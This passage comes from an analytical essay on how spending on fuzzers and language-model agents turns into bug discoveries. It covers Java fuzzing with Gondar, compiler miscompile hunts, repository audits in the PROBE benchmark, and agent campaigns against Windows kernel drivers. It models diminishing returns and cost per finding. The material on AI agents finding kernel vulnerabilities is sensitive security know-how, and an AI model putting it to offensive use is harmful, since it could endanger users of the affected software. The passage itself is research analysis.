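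Böhme and Falk simulated these machines by taking ordinary fuzzing campaigns and dividing the time of each discovery by the number of machines, as if a single campaign had gone faster. The proportional speed-up on known bugs therefore follows from the method and is not an independent observation. The method also assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real costs would be higher. In a small test of parallel fuzzing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share inputs scaled little better than 32 that ignored coverage.

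The probabilities also depend on the fuzzer. When the two authors asked practitioners on Twitter about the result, Cornelius Aschermann replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, since better ways of altering inputs can reduce the work needed to find it by orders of magnitude.

### More processors for Jazzer

Team Atlanta, which won an automated bug-finding competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, compared the two options directly. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a reference set of 54 known flaws in 22 open-source Java projects for *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*. Of these flaws, 19 were published vulnerabilities, 20 came from the competition, and the team inserted the other 15 (Team Atlanta, *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*).

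Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, first ran with 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target, and then with 50 cores for 24 hours. The cost rose about 33-fold, from $98 to $3,264. Jazzer triggered 8 of the 54 flaws both times. With the larger budget, it reached the faulty code for 29 flaws instead of 26, but it triggered none of the extra three.

Five doublings of the number of inputs triggered no additional flaws, which is worse than a logarithmic return and looks like saturation. Half of the targets reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes. Most of the remaining flaws need inputs with a particular structure, such as a valid archive, which random changes almost never produce. In the model, the chance that an input detects one of these flaws is so small that 33 times as many inputs make no visible difference.

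Fleischer and colleagues then added language-model agents to Jazzer in a system called Gondar. One agent sifts a list of risky function calls. Another reads the code that leads to each call and writes inputs to reach it, and a third revises those inputs until one triggers the flaw. The agents and the fuzzer pass inputs back and forth throughout. Each configuration below includes the same $98 of fuzzing unless stated otherwise:

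| Configuration | Total cost | Flaws triggered, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone | $98 | 8 |
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores for 24 hours | $3,264 | 8 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | $148 | 29 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | $182 | 27 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | $392 | 35 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | $2,429 | 37 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 |

After the $98 search, spending another $3,166 on fuzzing triggered no additional flaws, while spending $50 on tokens for a small open-weight model triggered 21 more (arithmetic).

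The benchmark somewhat favours agents. It contains only flaws that arise from risky function calls, the kind Gondar targets, and Gondar takes the class of flaw to look for as an input. The models may have seen some of the published vulnerabilities in training, although 32 of the 54 flaws were either inserted by the team or still unpublished at the known training cutoffs. Memorisation can't explain most of the gain, because a simpler agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the fuzzer, triggered only 16 flaws even though the team told it where each one was.

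The fuzzer still contributed. With GPT-5, the combined system triggered seven flaws that neither Jazzer nor the agents had triggered alone. In one case, in Apache ZooKeeper, the agent wrote an archive that came close to triggering the flaw, and Jazzer's random changes produced a version that triggered it.

The returns on agents also diminish. Going from GPT-OSS-120B to GLM-5 costs $244 more and triggers six more flaws, which works out to about $41 each. Going from GLM-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro triggers another six, at about $443 each. These are the costs of switching to a more expensive model, so they don't show how many more flaws extra runs of the same model would trigger. Returns must also level off because the reference set contains only 54 flaws. No version of Gondar triggered the last 11, mostly because the inputs needed were too complex for these models, nearly all of which date from 2025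 or earlier.

### The compiler bug hunt

Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, provided an unplanned comparison of random testing and AI agents by trying both within a few weeks while working for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a miscompile is a translation that changes what the program does. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes his search for miscompiles in NVIDIA's compiler ptxas and in LLVM, an open-source compiler project with separate parts, called backends, for different processors.

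In January he wrote his first fuzzer with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It found five bugs in one part of LLVM over a few weeks and then slowed down. In May he had a newer model write a fuzzer for ptxas, and within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled. A week later he had about 80. A fuzzer for LLVM's backend for AMD graphics chips found bugs at a similar rate. Then both new fuzzers also slowed down, and finding new bugs took hours.

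Lebar then asked Claude to read the LLVM source code using 50 subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a job) at a time. The subagents reported a bug about every four minutes in the AMD backend and almost two a minute in the backend for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. He saw no sign of the rate slowing before he stopped them.

Every fuzzer find came with a program that behaved differently after compilation, and AMD had already fixed five of those in its backend. The subagents relied on their own judgement about the code, and Lebar writes that they were sometimes wrong. He had checked about 30 of their reports, or around 20% of the x86 ones, but gives no error rate. He considers their finds less severe on average than the fuzzer's, though one was a very serious error that could silently corrupt data and that a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding.

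**Duplicates.** The model altered the fuzzer after each find so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug, but Lebar still thinks some of the 40 ptxas programs share a cause. He doesn't describe any check for duplicates among the subagents' reports. He also doesn't say whether the subagents could see each other's finds or how they divided up the code, so it is unclear whether to treat them as separate runs or one campaign.

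If 30 reports are 20% of the x86 total, there were about 150 x86 reports. At almost two a minute, the subagents would have taken an estimated 80 minutes to produce them. The whole subagent search, including the AMD backend, lasted a few hours.

The subagents ran for a few hours and cost more than $10,000, while a few days of work on the fuzzer cost Lebar about $1,000 when he paid by the token. If those times were four hours and three days, and spending was even, the subagents cost about $2,500 an hour and the fuzzer about $14. At one bug every four minutes, each AMD report from the subagents cost about $170, while each x86 report cost about $22. A fuzzer that needed four hours per bug would have cost about $56 per bug. The drop from hours to minutes per bug therefore mostly reflects how much faster Lebar was spending money. On the AMD backend, the subagents may even have cost more per find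 than the slowed fuzzer. These estimates are rough and leave out the fuzzer's machine time and the cost of checking.

Given these checks, the claim that the search showed no slowing isn't evidence of constant returns. Without deduplication, a steady rate of reports is weak evidence of a steady rate of new findings, because duplicates and false reports can make up the difference as new findings decline.

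Even if all 150 x86 reports were valid and distinct, 80 minutes was too short to show a gradual decline. Suppose the backend contained 1,500 bugs that the subagents could find, all equally easy to find. After 150 finds, the rate would have dropped by 10%. At almost two finds a minute, a 20-minute period would yield about 38, give or take six by chance, so nobody watching would have noticed the drop. If there had been only 300 such bugs, the rate would have halved, and Lebar probably would have noticed. His observation is therefore some evidence against a small pool of bugs, provided that most of the reports were distinct.

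The division of work could also have kept the curve straight for a while. If each subagent read a different part of the code, each would find the easiest bugs in its own part, and the rate of discovery would stay steady until the subagents began rereading the same code.

### A new method restarts the curve

A change of method, like a change of model, gives every bug a new detection probability. Bugs that are hard to trigger with random inputs may be easy to notice by reading the code, so the first runs with a new method make all the findings that are easy with that method. In the 10-plus-100 example, run 51 adds 0.61 new findings on average. If someone then switches to a method that can make only ten other findings, each with probability 0.5 per run, its first run adds 5 on average, about eight times what the old method would have added, but its sixth adds only 0.16. A high initial rate shows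 that the methods differ, but only later runs show how quickly the new method's returns diminish.

In Lebar's account, every search that ran long enough slowed down, including the fuzzers that a better model had written. He stopped the subagents before anyone could tell whether they would slow down too. Soon afterwards he tried Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 with a new mode of its coding tool. In preliminary tests, the cost per bug of medium or high severity fell to perhaps a fifth, with what he calls "very large error bars". If that holds up, it is another restart, and bugs would cost less to find, but the search would still slow down as it went on.

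Restarts also give a buyer whose search has slowed down a reason to try a different method. Böhme and Falk's result implies that adding machines would help little, and in the Jazzer test a small amount spent on a different method produced far more than a large amount spent on the old one.

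## Repeated audits of twenty code repositories

Repeating the same audit on unchanged code can show whether the rate of discovery falls, which Lebar's short subagent search couldn't show. Paina and colleagues did this with PROBE, their benchmark of bug finding in whole repositories. They varied spending in two ways, by adding more reasoning within one audit and by running the same audit again.

### Building the reference set

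The team took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, including a PDF renderer, a charting library and a graph-algorithms package, and froze each one as it stood on 1 January 2025. They went through the 13,254 changes that maintainers made over the next 18 months. A language model classified 4,296 of these as bug fixes and extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from them. The team excluded almost half of the candidates because the faulty code didn't yet exist on the freeze date, or existed but still worked correctly. After merging duplicates, they had a reference set of 2,457 bugs that were in the frozen code and that maintainers later fixed.

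Recall is the share of these bugs that a run finds, and precision is the share of a run's findings that match one of them. The team checked 100 bugs from the reference set by hand and rejected 12. Such errors slightly distort every recall figure but matter less for comparisons between budgets.

A run consists of 740 passes. Each pass is a separate agent session that audits one small group of files, with access to the rest of the repository and a short document describing the project. Claude Sonnet 5 found 0.6% of the reference bugs when it audited each repository in a single session, and 7.9% with the passes. Recall rose 13-fold while the cost rose about 4.5-fold, from $94 to $421, because the single sessions ended long before the model had found all the bugs it could.

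To decide whether a finding matches a reference bug, a filter first compares the line numbers, wording and code in the two reports and discards pairs with nothing in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then applies the same root-cause test that the team used to merge repeated runs. On 307 findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the matcher had about 99% precision and about 98% recall.

### Paying for more reasoning

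Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, at four levels of effort, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol at three. The last two columns are calculated by comparing each row with the one above it.

| Model and effort | Cost of a run | Recall | Percentage points per extra dollar | Elasticity of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
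| Luna, low | $8 | 5.3% | | |
| Luna, medium | $15 | 7.6% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Luna, high | $55 | 13.0% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Luna, extra high | $131 | 17.3% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Sol, low | $276 | 11.4% | | |
| Sol, medium | $678 | 16.9% | 0.014 | 0.44 |
| Sol, high | $1,185 | 20.8% | 0.008 | 0.37 |

Luna's marginal return falls by a factor of almost six between the first increase in effort and the last. Each extra reference bug costs about $0.12 in the step from low to medium effort, $0.30 in the next step and $0.73 in the last. The average cost per bug at the highest setting is only $0.31, so a buyer who relied on the average would underestimate the price of the next bug by more than half.

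The curve is flatter than a power law, since the elasticity keeps falling, but it isn't quite logarithmic, since the gain from each doubling of Luna's cost rose from about 2.5 percentage points in the first step to 2.9 in the second and 3.4 in the third. Four points are too few to determine its shape, and apart from Luna at medium effort, each setting had only one run. The differences between settings are still real, because recall across the ten medium-effort runs had a standard deviation of only 0.48 percentage points.

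Sol is poor value over most of this range. At medium effort, it cost five times as much as Luna at its highest setting and found slightly fewer of the reference bugs. At high effort, Sol found 88 more bugs than Luna did at extra high effort but cost $1,054 more, or about $12 per additional bug.

### Paying for the same audit again

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 costs $164 a run and found 15.9% of the reference bugs on average. Five runs together found 26.7%, counting every bug that at least one of them reported. Five times the cost therefore bought 1.7 times the recall, an elasticity of recall with respect to cost of 0.32. The four extra runs added about 265 reference bugs to the average single run's total, which works out to about $2.50 per added bug.

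The union of the five runs still has the highest recall in the study. It cost $820, compared with $1,185 for the single run of Sol at high effort that had 20.8% recall. Memorized fixes may have raised Muse Spark's recall. Meta released the model after the 18-month window closed and has not published a cut-off date for its training data, so the data could include the fixes.

The later runs also added fewer reference bugs per finding, which the count of distinct findings does not show. An average Muse Spark run made about 7,770 distinct findings, and the five runs together made 15,233, or 1.96 times as many, but recall rose only 1.7-fold. An average run contained about 5.0 reference bugs per hundred distinct findings, compared with about 3.6 per hundred among the findings that the other runs added (our calculation). Findings that turn up rarely are less often the ones that maintainers fix.

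So repetition can also serve as a filter. If a buyer keeps only the findings that all ten medium-effort Luna runs reported, precision rises to 10.5%, from 7.0% for an average run. Requiring fewer repeats gives a precision between the two.

Ten medium-effort runs of Luna yielded about 50 distinct findings per dollar, before the cost of merging them. One run at the highest effort cost $131 and produced 6,636 findings. Judging by the medium-effort runs, perhaps 5% of these were duplicates, so the single run yielded roughly as many distinct findings per dollar. But merging the ten runs cost several times as much as the runs themselves, so one run at the highest effort is much cheaper for a buyer who wants a clean list.

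### The stable-beta model

To explain the overlap between runs, Paina's team fitted a version of the detection-probability model in which the findings have a whole spectrum of detection probabilities. They used a stable-beta process, a model from Bayesian statistics for data in which each observation shows some subset of an unlimited list of features. Here a run is an observation and a finding is a feature. The expected density of findings with detection probability $p$ is

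$$\nu(p)=C\,p^{-1-\sigma}(1-p)^{c+\sigma-1},$$

where $C$ is a constant that makes the expected number of findings per run equal to $\alpha$. The other two parameters determine the shape. A larger $c$ means less overlap between runs. The discount $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how quickly findings multiply as $p$ approaches zero.

| | Expected findings per run, $\alpha$ | $c$ | $\sigma$ |
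|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 10 runs | 2,644 | 0.254 | 0.287 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 5 runs | 7,772 | 0.172 | 0.263 |

In this model, a second run is expected to repeat a fraction $(1-\sigma)/(1+c)$ of the first run's findings. This fraction is 57% for Luna and 63% for Muse Spark, the same as the observed averages.

These parameters imply that nearly every run reports a large group of the same findings. All ten Luna runs should have about 555 findings in common, roughly a fifth of what a single run reports. About 2,950 of the 7,472 distinct findings should be singletons. The density also rises so steeply near zero that the pool of rare findings is infinite, although any single run reports only finitely many.

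The return on the next run is the average of $p(1-p)^n$ over the spectrum, just as it was for a finite list. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) derives it as

$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,\nu(p)\,dp.$$

For the stable-beta density, the integral leads to a simple rule. Run $n+1$ adds

$$\frac{n-1+c+\sigma}{n+c}$$

times as many new findings as run $n$ did. For Luna, the ratio is 0.43 after the first run, so the second adds about 1,141 new findings to the first 2,644. The ratio is 0.68 after the second run and 0.93 after the tenth. Each run adds less than the one before, but the decline keeps getting slower. The table below applies the rule at $15 a run, leaving out the cost of merging and checking.

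| Luna run | New findings in that run | Distinct findings so far | Run cost per new finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,644 | 2,644 | $0.006 |
| 2 | 1,141 | 3,785 | $0.013 |
| 5 | 507 | 5,681 | $0.03 |
| 10 | 295 | 7,472 | $0.05 |
| 20 | 176 | 9,650 | $0.09 |
| 100 | 55 | 16,700 | $0.27 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 34,600 | $1.40 |

The actual totals were 5,689 distinct findings after five runs and 7,472 after ten. Everything beyond the tenth run is extrapolation. The fitted curve eventually grows as $n^\sigma$, so each doubling of the number of runs then adds about 22%. Its elasticity is about 0.37 after ten runs and falls towards 0.29. Chao2, which assumes a finite total, would estimate that total at about 11,000, which the fitted curve passes around run 29.

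### How far the evidence supports a power law

The continued growth requires $\sigma > 0$. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2011) studies the power laws that this third parameter makes possible. Without it, the expected number of new features in round $n$ is proportional to $1/(\theta+n-1)$ for a constant $\theta$ (*Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, 2012). New findings then fall off roughly as $1/n$, so the total grows only logarithmically.

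Paina and colleagues also tried models with a finite pool of findings. The most flexible of these lets detection probabilities vary according to a beta distribution. Its best fit lies at the edge of its allowed range, where it is almost the same as the logarithmic model. The data reject it decisively, with a chi-squared statistic of 402 on 7 degrees of freedom for Luna. The stable-beta model is not rejected at the 5% level on either Luna (chi-squared 13.3, $p=0.064$) or Muse Spark ($p=0.36$).

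The choice between them matters for a long search. With the parameters from that near-logarithmic fit, 100 Luna runs would produce about 12,700 distinct findings instead of 16,700, and 1,000 runs would produce about 18,000 instead of 34,600 (calculated).

Matching errors could explain part of the difference. The near-logarithmic fit implies about 2,350 singletons after ten Luna runs, some 600 fewer than the stable-beta fit, and much of the evidence for the power law comes from this gap. The ten runs contained roughly 19,000 repeat reports, and the matcher missed 2.4% of true matches in the validation test. If it missed the same share of repeats, and each missed repeat became a false singleton, there would be about 450 false singletons, or three-quarters of the gap.

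This calculation is pessimistic because a repeat may have several earlier reports to match, and wrong merges remove singletons. The matcher's error rate comes from only 67 matches. Still, results from a slightly better matcher might not have ruled out the logarithmic model. Matching errors could explain only a fraction of what the last five runs added, so the evidence for continued discovery over the first ten runs is much stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast at run 100.

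### Real and false findings in the rare pool

Paina's team use the finite number of bugs in a frozen repository to put a lower bound on the share of false findings. If the repositories contain $U$ real bugs and the runs have produced $K$ distinct findings, at least a fraction $1-U/K$ of the findings are false. With 10,000 real bugs, at least 40% of the 16,700 findings forecast for 100 runs would be false. With 20,000, the bound is zero. Nobody has an upper limit for $U$, so the bound can't be used to work out how many findings are false at any actual budget.

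A defect counts as a real bug only if a maintainer would fix it when shown both the defect and a fix. Even a genuine malfunction counts as a false positive if no maintainer would bother to fix it.

A rough calculation is possible under a looser standard, which asks only whether the reported misbehavior occurs at all. A panel of language models examined 100 findings from one Luna run and reached a verdict on 95, rejecting 10. At that rate, an average run contains about 280 invalid findings. Invalid findings would make up only 4% of the ten-run union if every run repeated the same 280, but 37%, or about 2,800 findings, if none recurred. In the second case, nearly all the singletons would be false, and most of the apparent new discoveries would be errors.

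The truth is probably between these extremes. An agent can misread the same function the same way in every run, and a real bug can be so hard to notice that only one run in ten reports it. Validating a sample of singletons separately from the findings that many runs share would narrow the range. Until then, the curve of distinct findings is an upper estimate of the curve of distinct real bugs.

### Agreement between models

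Other models mostly repeat what Luna finds reliably and rarely find what it misses. They found 87% of the reference bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, and 5% of those that no Luna run had found. A random selection of bugs within each bug type, at the same overall recall, would have included 12% to 17% of the bugs in each group, regardless of how many Luna runs had found them.

The chance of finding a bug therefore depends largely on the bug itself, at least across the models the team tested. Recall also varied by project, and the order of the 20 projects was much the same across models. Average recall was about 3% on sqlglot, which parses database queries, and over 40% on the template engine liquidjs.

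Nine Luna runs missed at most about 2,270 reference bugs. A run of another model would find 5% of those, or up to roughly 110, compared with about 188 for a single Luna run starting from nothing. The second model is therefore still useful, but much of the money spent on it goes to rediscovering bugs that Luna already found.

Agents' findings resemble each other much more than they resemble maintainers' fixes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons account for 18.5% of agents' findings and 9.9% of maintainers' fixes. Code that handles some kinds of supported input but omits another accounts for 7.7% of findings and 18.0% of fixes. Even within a single type of error, the overlap between two Luna runs was typically 6.3 times as great as the overlap between a Luna run and the maintainers' fixes.

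The likely reason is that agents search mostly by reading code, which is a good way to notice a suspicious comparison. Bugs that only show up in a particular software environment make up 10.8% of the bugs maintainers fix but 4.7% of agents' findings. For bugs that only show up when a person looks at the output, the figures are 3.8% and 0.7%. Adding more runs or more models of the same kind does little to close these gaps. Agents that used the software the way its users do might increase the rate of new findings again, as changes of method did in the fuzzing comparisons, but the team didn't test this.

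### Valid bugs that maintainers leave alone

No single run had a precision above 8.1%, but most of the findings that matched no reference bug describe real misbehavior. The panel of language models examined 900 findings from nine models, and its members had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. Excluding undecided cases, the panel confirmed 85% of all the findings and 84% of the unmatched ones. The confirmation rate ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and Sol. Muse Spark scored 71%, so some of its many findings were noise.

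One author graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The author and the panel agreed on 93% of the findings that both decided, and in all nine disagreements the panel accepted a finding that the author rejected. The author was unsure about another 43 findings, 35 of which the panel had confirmed. The share of valid findings among those the author decided works out to 75%, so the 85% figure is probably somewhat too high.

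Maintainers won't necessarily fix the valid findings. The team extrapolated from past fix rates in the frozen code and estimated that maintainers would fix about 7,200 to 9,400 bugs within ten years, including the 2,457 they had already fixed. Agents showed no clear tendency to find bugs that maintainers fixed early rather than late in the window. If that holds for later fixes, precision would rise from about 7% to between 21% and 27% after ten years. More than two-thirds of the valid findings would still be unfixed.

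The value of these findings is open to dispute. One reading is that most are trivial, and that maintainers' choices show they have better things to do. Paina and colleagues lean toward this reading. They argue that if maintainers only lacked time, the bugs they left alone would be of the same types as the ones they fixed, but the types differ.

The other reading is that maintainers mostly fix the bugs they hear about. Users report a crash or a garbled chart, but a subtly wrong calculation may go unnoticed for years and may matter more than the chart. The difference in types would then reflect how bugs get noticed. The team's explanation, that people are more likely to notice visible failures, fits this reading just as well. The ten-year forecast is also about maintainers who never receive the agents' reports, but a maintainer who gets a confirmed bug with a suggested fix might well accept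 the fix.

Sending a sample of the confirmed findings to the maintainers and counting how many they accept would do much to settle this, but PROBE doesn't include such a test. Paina and Müller also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they work at LogicStar (2026), which promotes its own bug finder as better than Claude Code at finding the bugs that matter. Which reading is right affects the value of a marginal finding, but not the counts or costs of repeated runs.

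### Returns once checking is included

The panel's work cost $772, or $0.86 per finding. This is small compared with an engineer's time, but large compared with the half a cent that Luna spends to produce a finding at medium effort. If a buyer had every Luna finding checked at this price, the bill would look like this (arithmetic):

| Luna effort | Run | Run and checks | Reference bugs found | Cost per reference bug, run only | Cost per reference bug, with checks |
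|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $8 | $1,751 | 129 | $0.06 | $13.60 |
| Medium | $15 | $2,401 | 188 | $0.08 | $12.80 |
| High | $55 | $4,370 | 320 | $0.17 | $13.70 |
| Extra high | $131 | $5,838 | 424 | $0.31 | $13.80 |

The elasticity across the whole range is about 0.42 when measured against the cost of the run alone. It rises to 0.99, or almost constant returns, when the cost of checking the findings is included. Precision barely changes with effort, so every extra thousand findings costs $860 to check and contains about 70 that match a reference bug. The rising cost of the model's reasoning barely affects the total cost.

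Repetition is less cost-effective, because the additional findings match the reference set less often. Including checks, an average Muse Spark run costs about $17.50 per reference bug. The bugs that the other four runs add cost about $27 each, before the cost of merging. A buyer who pays for checking therefore has little reason to save on reasoning effort, and more reason to select which findings from repeated runs to check.

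## Long searches for flaws in Windows kernel code

A PROBE run went through each group of files once and then stopped, so extra money could only buy deeper reasoning or another audit. DeepBinary (Kim and colleagues, November 2026) instead gave each agent a single program, about a day to work on it, and access to its own earlier reports. The benchmark therefore measures how the rate of discovery changes within one long campaign.

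### How a campaign works

The twelve targets are parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Six handle file systems and disk images, three serve requests from programs on the same computer, and three handle network traffic. Microsoft doesn't publish their source code, so the agent reads them with a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and studies crashes with a debugger. All twelve come from the Windows 11 update of 9 December 2025.

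Seven models each ran one campaign per target, 84 in total. The agent's task was to find every valid, distinct crash in the target named in its prompt, with no hints about where to look. Software kept the agent working until it had produced 3 million output tokens, including its reasoning. This took a calculated average of about 24 hours. Each campaign ran on a fresh, isolated pair of virtual machines, so nothing carried over from one to the next.

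For every flaw it claims, the agent submits an explanation of the root cause and a test program that causes a crash. An automated judge rebuilds the test program and runs it on four fresh pairs of machines. The program passes if it causes a crash in at least one of the four attempts. GPT-6 Sol then assesses, in a single query, whether the explanation fits the crash records, how serious the flaw is, and whether the report counts as a duplicate of an earlier one from the campaign under the minimal-fix rule.

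GPT-6 Sol therefore graded its own reports as well as its competitors'. To test the judge, Kim's team attached wrong explanations to 30 real crashes. Sol rejected all 30 every time, while Claude Opus 5, in the same role, occasionally accepted one. The team wrote these explanations themselves, and agents' real mistakes may be harder to spot. In the main comparison, human reviewers overturned one of the judge's 277 acceptances. A grant from OpenAI supported the experiments.

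### Findings from each million tokens

The table gives distinct findings across all twelve targets, so "the third million" means the third million output tokens in each of a model's twelve campaigns. The last column is an estimate that assumes each million tokens cost a third of the total.

| Model | Distinct findings in successive millions | Total | Token cost | Average cost per finding | Estimated cost per finding in the third million |
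|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51, 22, 43 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 | $33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 in the first two, then 14 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 | $233 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18, 6, 1 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 | $1,373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10, 7, 2 | 19 | $208 | $11 | $35 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 in the first two, then 8 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 | $103 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 in the first two, then 5 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 | $335 |
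| GPT-6 Luna | 4 in the first two, then 0 | 4 | $92 | $23 | nothing found for $31 |

The assumption of equal cost is fairly accurate for the seven models together. The first million cost $8,400 and all three cost $26,000, which leaves an average of $8,800 for each of the other two. The cost per million may have varied more for individual models.

Kim and colleagues also give a separate cost of about $1,500 for Sol's first million. That is $29 per finding, compared with $43 per finding over the remaining two million. If the second and third million cost the same as each other, the marginal cost per finding was about $64 in the second and $33 in the third.

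Across all seven models, the third million produced 73 findings, down from an average of about 88 in each of the first two. These counts give an elasticity of about 0.86 over that last step, so returns diminished only slightly overall. The elasticity varied widely by model, from about 0.1 for Grok and 0.3 for DeepSeek to above 1 for Sol, Kimi and GLM, although the counts for Kimi and GLM are very small.

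Grok came close to saturation, with one new finding in its last 12 million tokens. Sol made 43 findings in its last 12 million on the same twelve programs, so the programs still had many flaws when Grok had nearly stopped finding them. Microsoft's updates over the following nine months also suggest this, since they fixed 228 vulnerabilities already present in the tested versions, and 170 of those fixes matched no finding by any model.

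### Which model should get the next dollar

Grok and Kimi both average $165 per finding, but in the third million a finding cost roughly thirteen times as much with Grok as with Kimi. DeepSeek's average is less than a third of Sol's, yet their estimated costs per finding in the third million are almost equal. These averages are a poor guide to which model to pay for next, because they include the cheap early findings, which the buyer already has.

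The marginal cost of the last million tokens can also mislead a buyer, who needs to know the cost of the next million. After two million tokens, Sol's yield had fallen by 57%, Grok's by 67% and DeepSeek's by 30%. Sol then added 43 findings in the third million and DeepSeek added two, but a buyer who judged by the earlier declines would have extended DeepSeek first and might well have stopped Sol.

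On a new program, the cost of the first million is the better guide, and by that measure DeepSeek would look best, at about $7 per finding, compared with $29 for Sol and $76 for Grok (the figures for DeepSeek and Grok assume equal cost per million). On the same twelve programs, a buyer could repeat DeepSeek's campaigns twenty times for slightly less than Sol's total cost, but many of the findings would be repeats. If the overlap were the same as in the stable-beta fit to Luna's PROBE runs, the twenty repetitions would produce about 70 distinct findings, at about $60 each instead of $11. That overlap comes from a different model and task, so the $60 only illustrates how much the average cost per finding can rise with repetition.

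The target can matter more than the model. Three drivers that read disk images account for 186 of the 248 findings, or 75%. Sol made 99 findings in those three drivers and 17 in the other nine targets. Assuming every campaign cost the same, Sol's cost works out to about $11 per finding in the three drivers and $190 elsewhere. Opus also made 17 findings in the other nine targets, so Sol's lead in the count comes entirely from the three drivers. Sol still cost less per finding in both groups. A buyer searching other software can't assume its flaws will be as easy to find as those in these drivers.

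All these prices will soon be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's newer models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. If that carries over to this kind of search, they will get more done with a million tokens than GPT-6 Sol did, and the checkpoints will fall at different stages of the search.

### Duplicates and failed reports

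A campaign's yield can fall because the agent writes fewer reports or because a smaller share of them add something new. DeepSeek's reports fell from 10 to 8 to 6 over the three intervals (calculated from its published precision), while the share that were distinct findings fell from 100% to 88% to 33%. Grok wrote 12 reports in both its second and third million, so its drop from six findings to one came entirely from fewer reports adding something new.

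Some reports add nothing because they repeat an earlier one or fail validation, and the proportion of each varies greatly by model.

| Models | Reports that added nothing | Valid duplicates | Failed validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Opus | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| The other five | 55 | 8 | 47 |

For Sol and Opus, most of the wasted reports described real flaws that the same campaign had already reported. The agents could see their earlier reports, so they had presumably failed to notice that one fix would cover both the old report and the new one. A growing share of such duplicates would suggest that the agent is running out of flaws it can find. The other five models mostly submitted claims that the judge could not confirm, which is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. A buyer who counted both kinds as "unproductive reports" might stop the search in either case, even though better checking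 before submission could make part of it productive.

The 58 reports that failed validation did so for different reasons. Twelve lacked a required file, and 21 had test programs that the judge couldn't build. In 24 cases the judge observed no crash, and in the last one the crash happened before the operation that the report identified as the cause. So more than half of the rejected reports failed before anyone had tested their claims. Ten of Kimi's 16 rejected reports had test programs that took too long to build, and some of these reports may describe real flaws. Kimi's 15 findings therefore include only the flaws it documented properly, and it may have found more.

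To diagnose a falling yield, one would count duplicates, unbuildable reports and disproved claims separately for each million tokens. Kim and colleagues publish these counts only for whole campaigns, which is enough to distinguish the models but leaves Grok's last million tokens partly unexplained. The five weaker models had eight duplicates in total, one of them Kimi's, so at most seven of Grok's 17 unproductive reports in that last million can be duplicates. By this calculation, at least ten were failures.

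The token prices leave out the cost of checking reports, but this is less of a problem here than in PROBE. The search cost about $78 in tokens for each report submitted (arithmetic), and the judge's query has only about 17,900 input tokens, compared with the 3 million tokens written in each campaign. The cost of the virtual machines, also left out, is probably larger, because each campaign used two of them for about a day. A person reviewing the reports would still notice the difference between Sol, which had 84% precision over the whole search, and Grok's last million tokens, where they would read twelve reports to find one new flaw.

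### Reading code and causing crashes

The seven models' findings trace back to flaws in 154 functions, which are named blocks of code. Every model opened at least 47% of them. GLM opened 113 of the 154 and reported flaws in 13, while Opus opened 90 and reported flaws in 52. After about 600,000 tokens, GLM found one flaw in a function that all six other models had opened within their first 58,000. Across the 84 campaigns, the number of functions an agent opened barely correlated with its number of findings ($-0.04$), although the records for twelve campaigns are incomplete.

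Since every finding needs a crash, Kim's team break the total down into three factors. If $R$ is the number of experiments an agent ran on the virtual machine, $h$ the number of crashes per 100 experiments, and $y$ the number of distinct findings per 100 crashes, then

$$U = R\times\frac{h}{100}\times\frac{y}{100}$$

is the number of distinct findings. This is true by definition, but it helps to locate the bottleneck:

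| Model | Experiments | Crashes per 100 experiments | Distinct findings per 100 crashes | Distinct findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13,283 | 3.2 | 27 | 116 |
| GLM 5.3 | about 12,600 | 0.6 | 17 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 1,400 | 4.0 | 45 | 25 |

GLM experimented almost as much as Sol, but its experiments rarely caused a crash. Grok had the highest crash rate of the seven models but ran few experiments, at roughly 26,000 output tokens per experiment compared with Sol's 2,700. Reading code made up 65% of Grok's tool calls, and using the virtual machine and debugger made up 7%.

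The formula can't show whether Grok would find far more if told to run more experiments, because its factors are not independent. A model that runs only its most promising experiments will have a high crash rate, which would probably fall if it ran ten times as many. Kim and colleagues deliberately left the strategy to the agent and didn't test a prompt that prescribed one. Grok's near-saturation therefore applies only to this prompt and these tools, and with a different prompt it might start finding new flaws again.

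### Sol's late recovery

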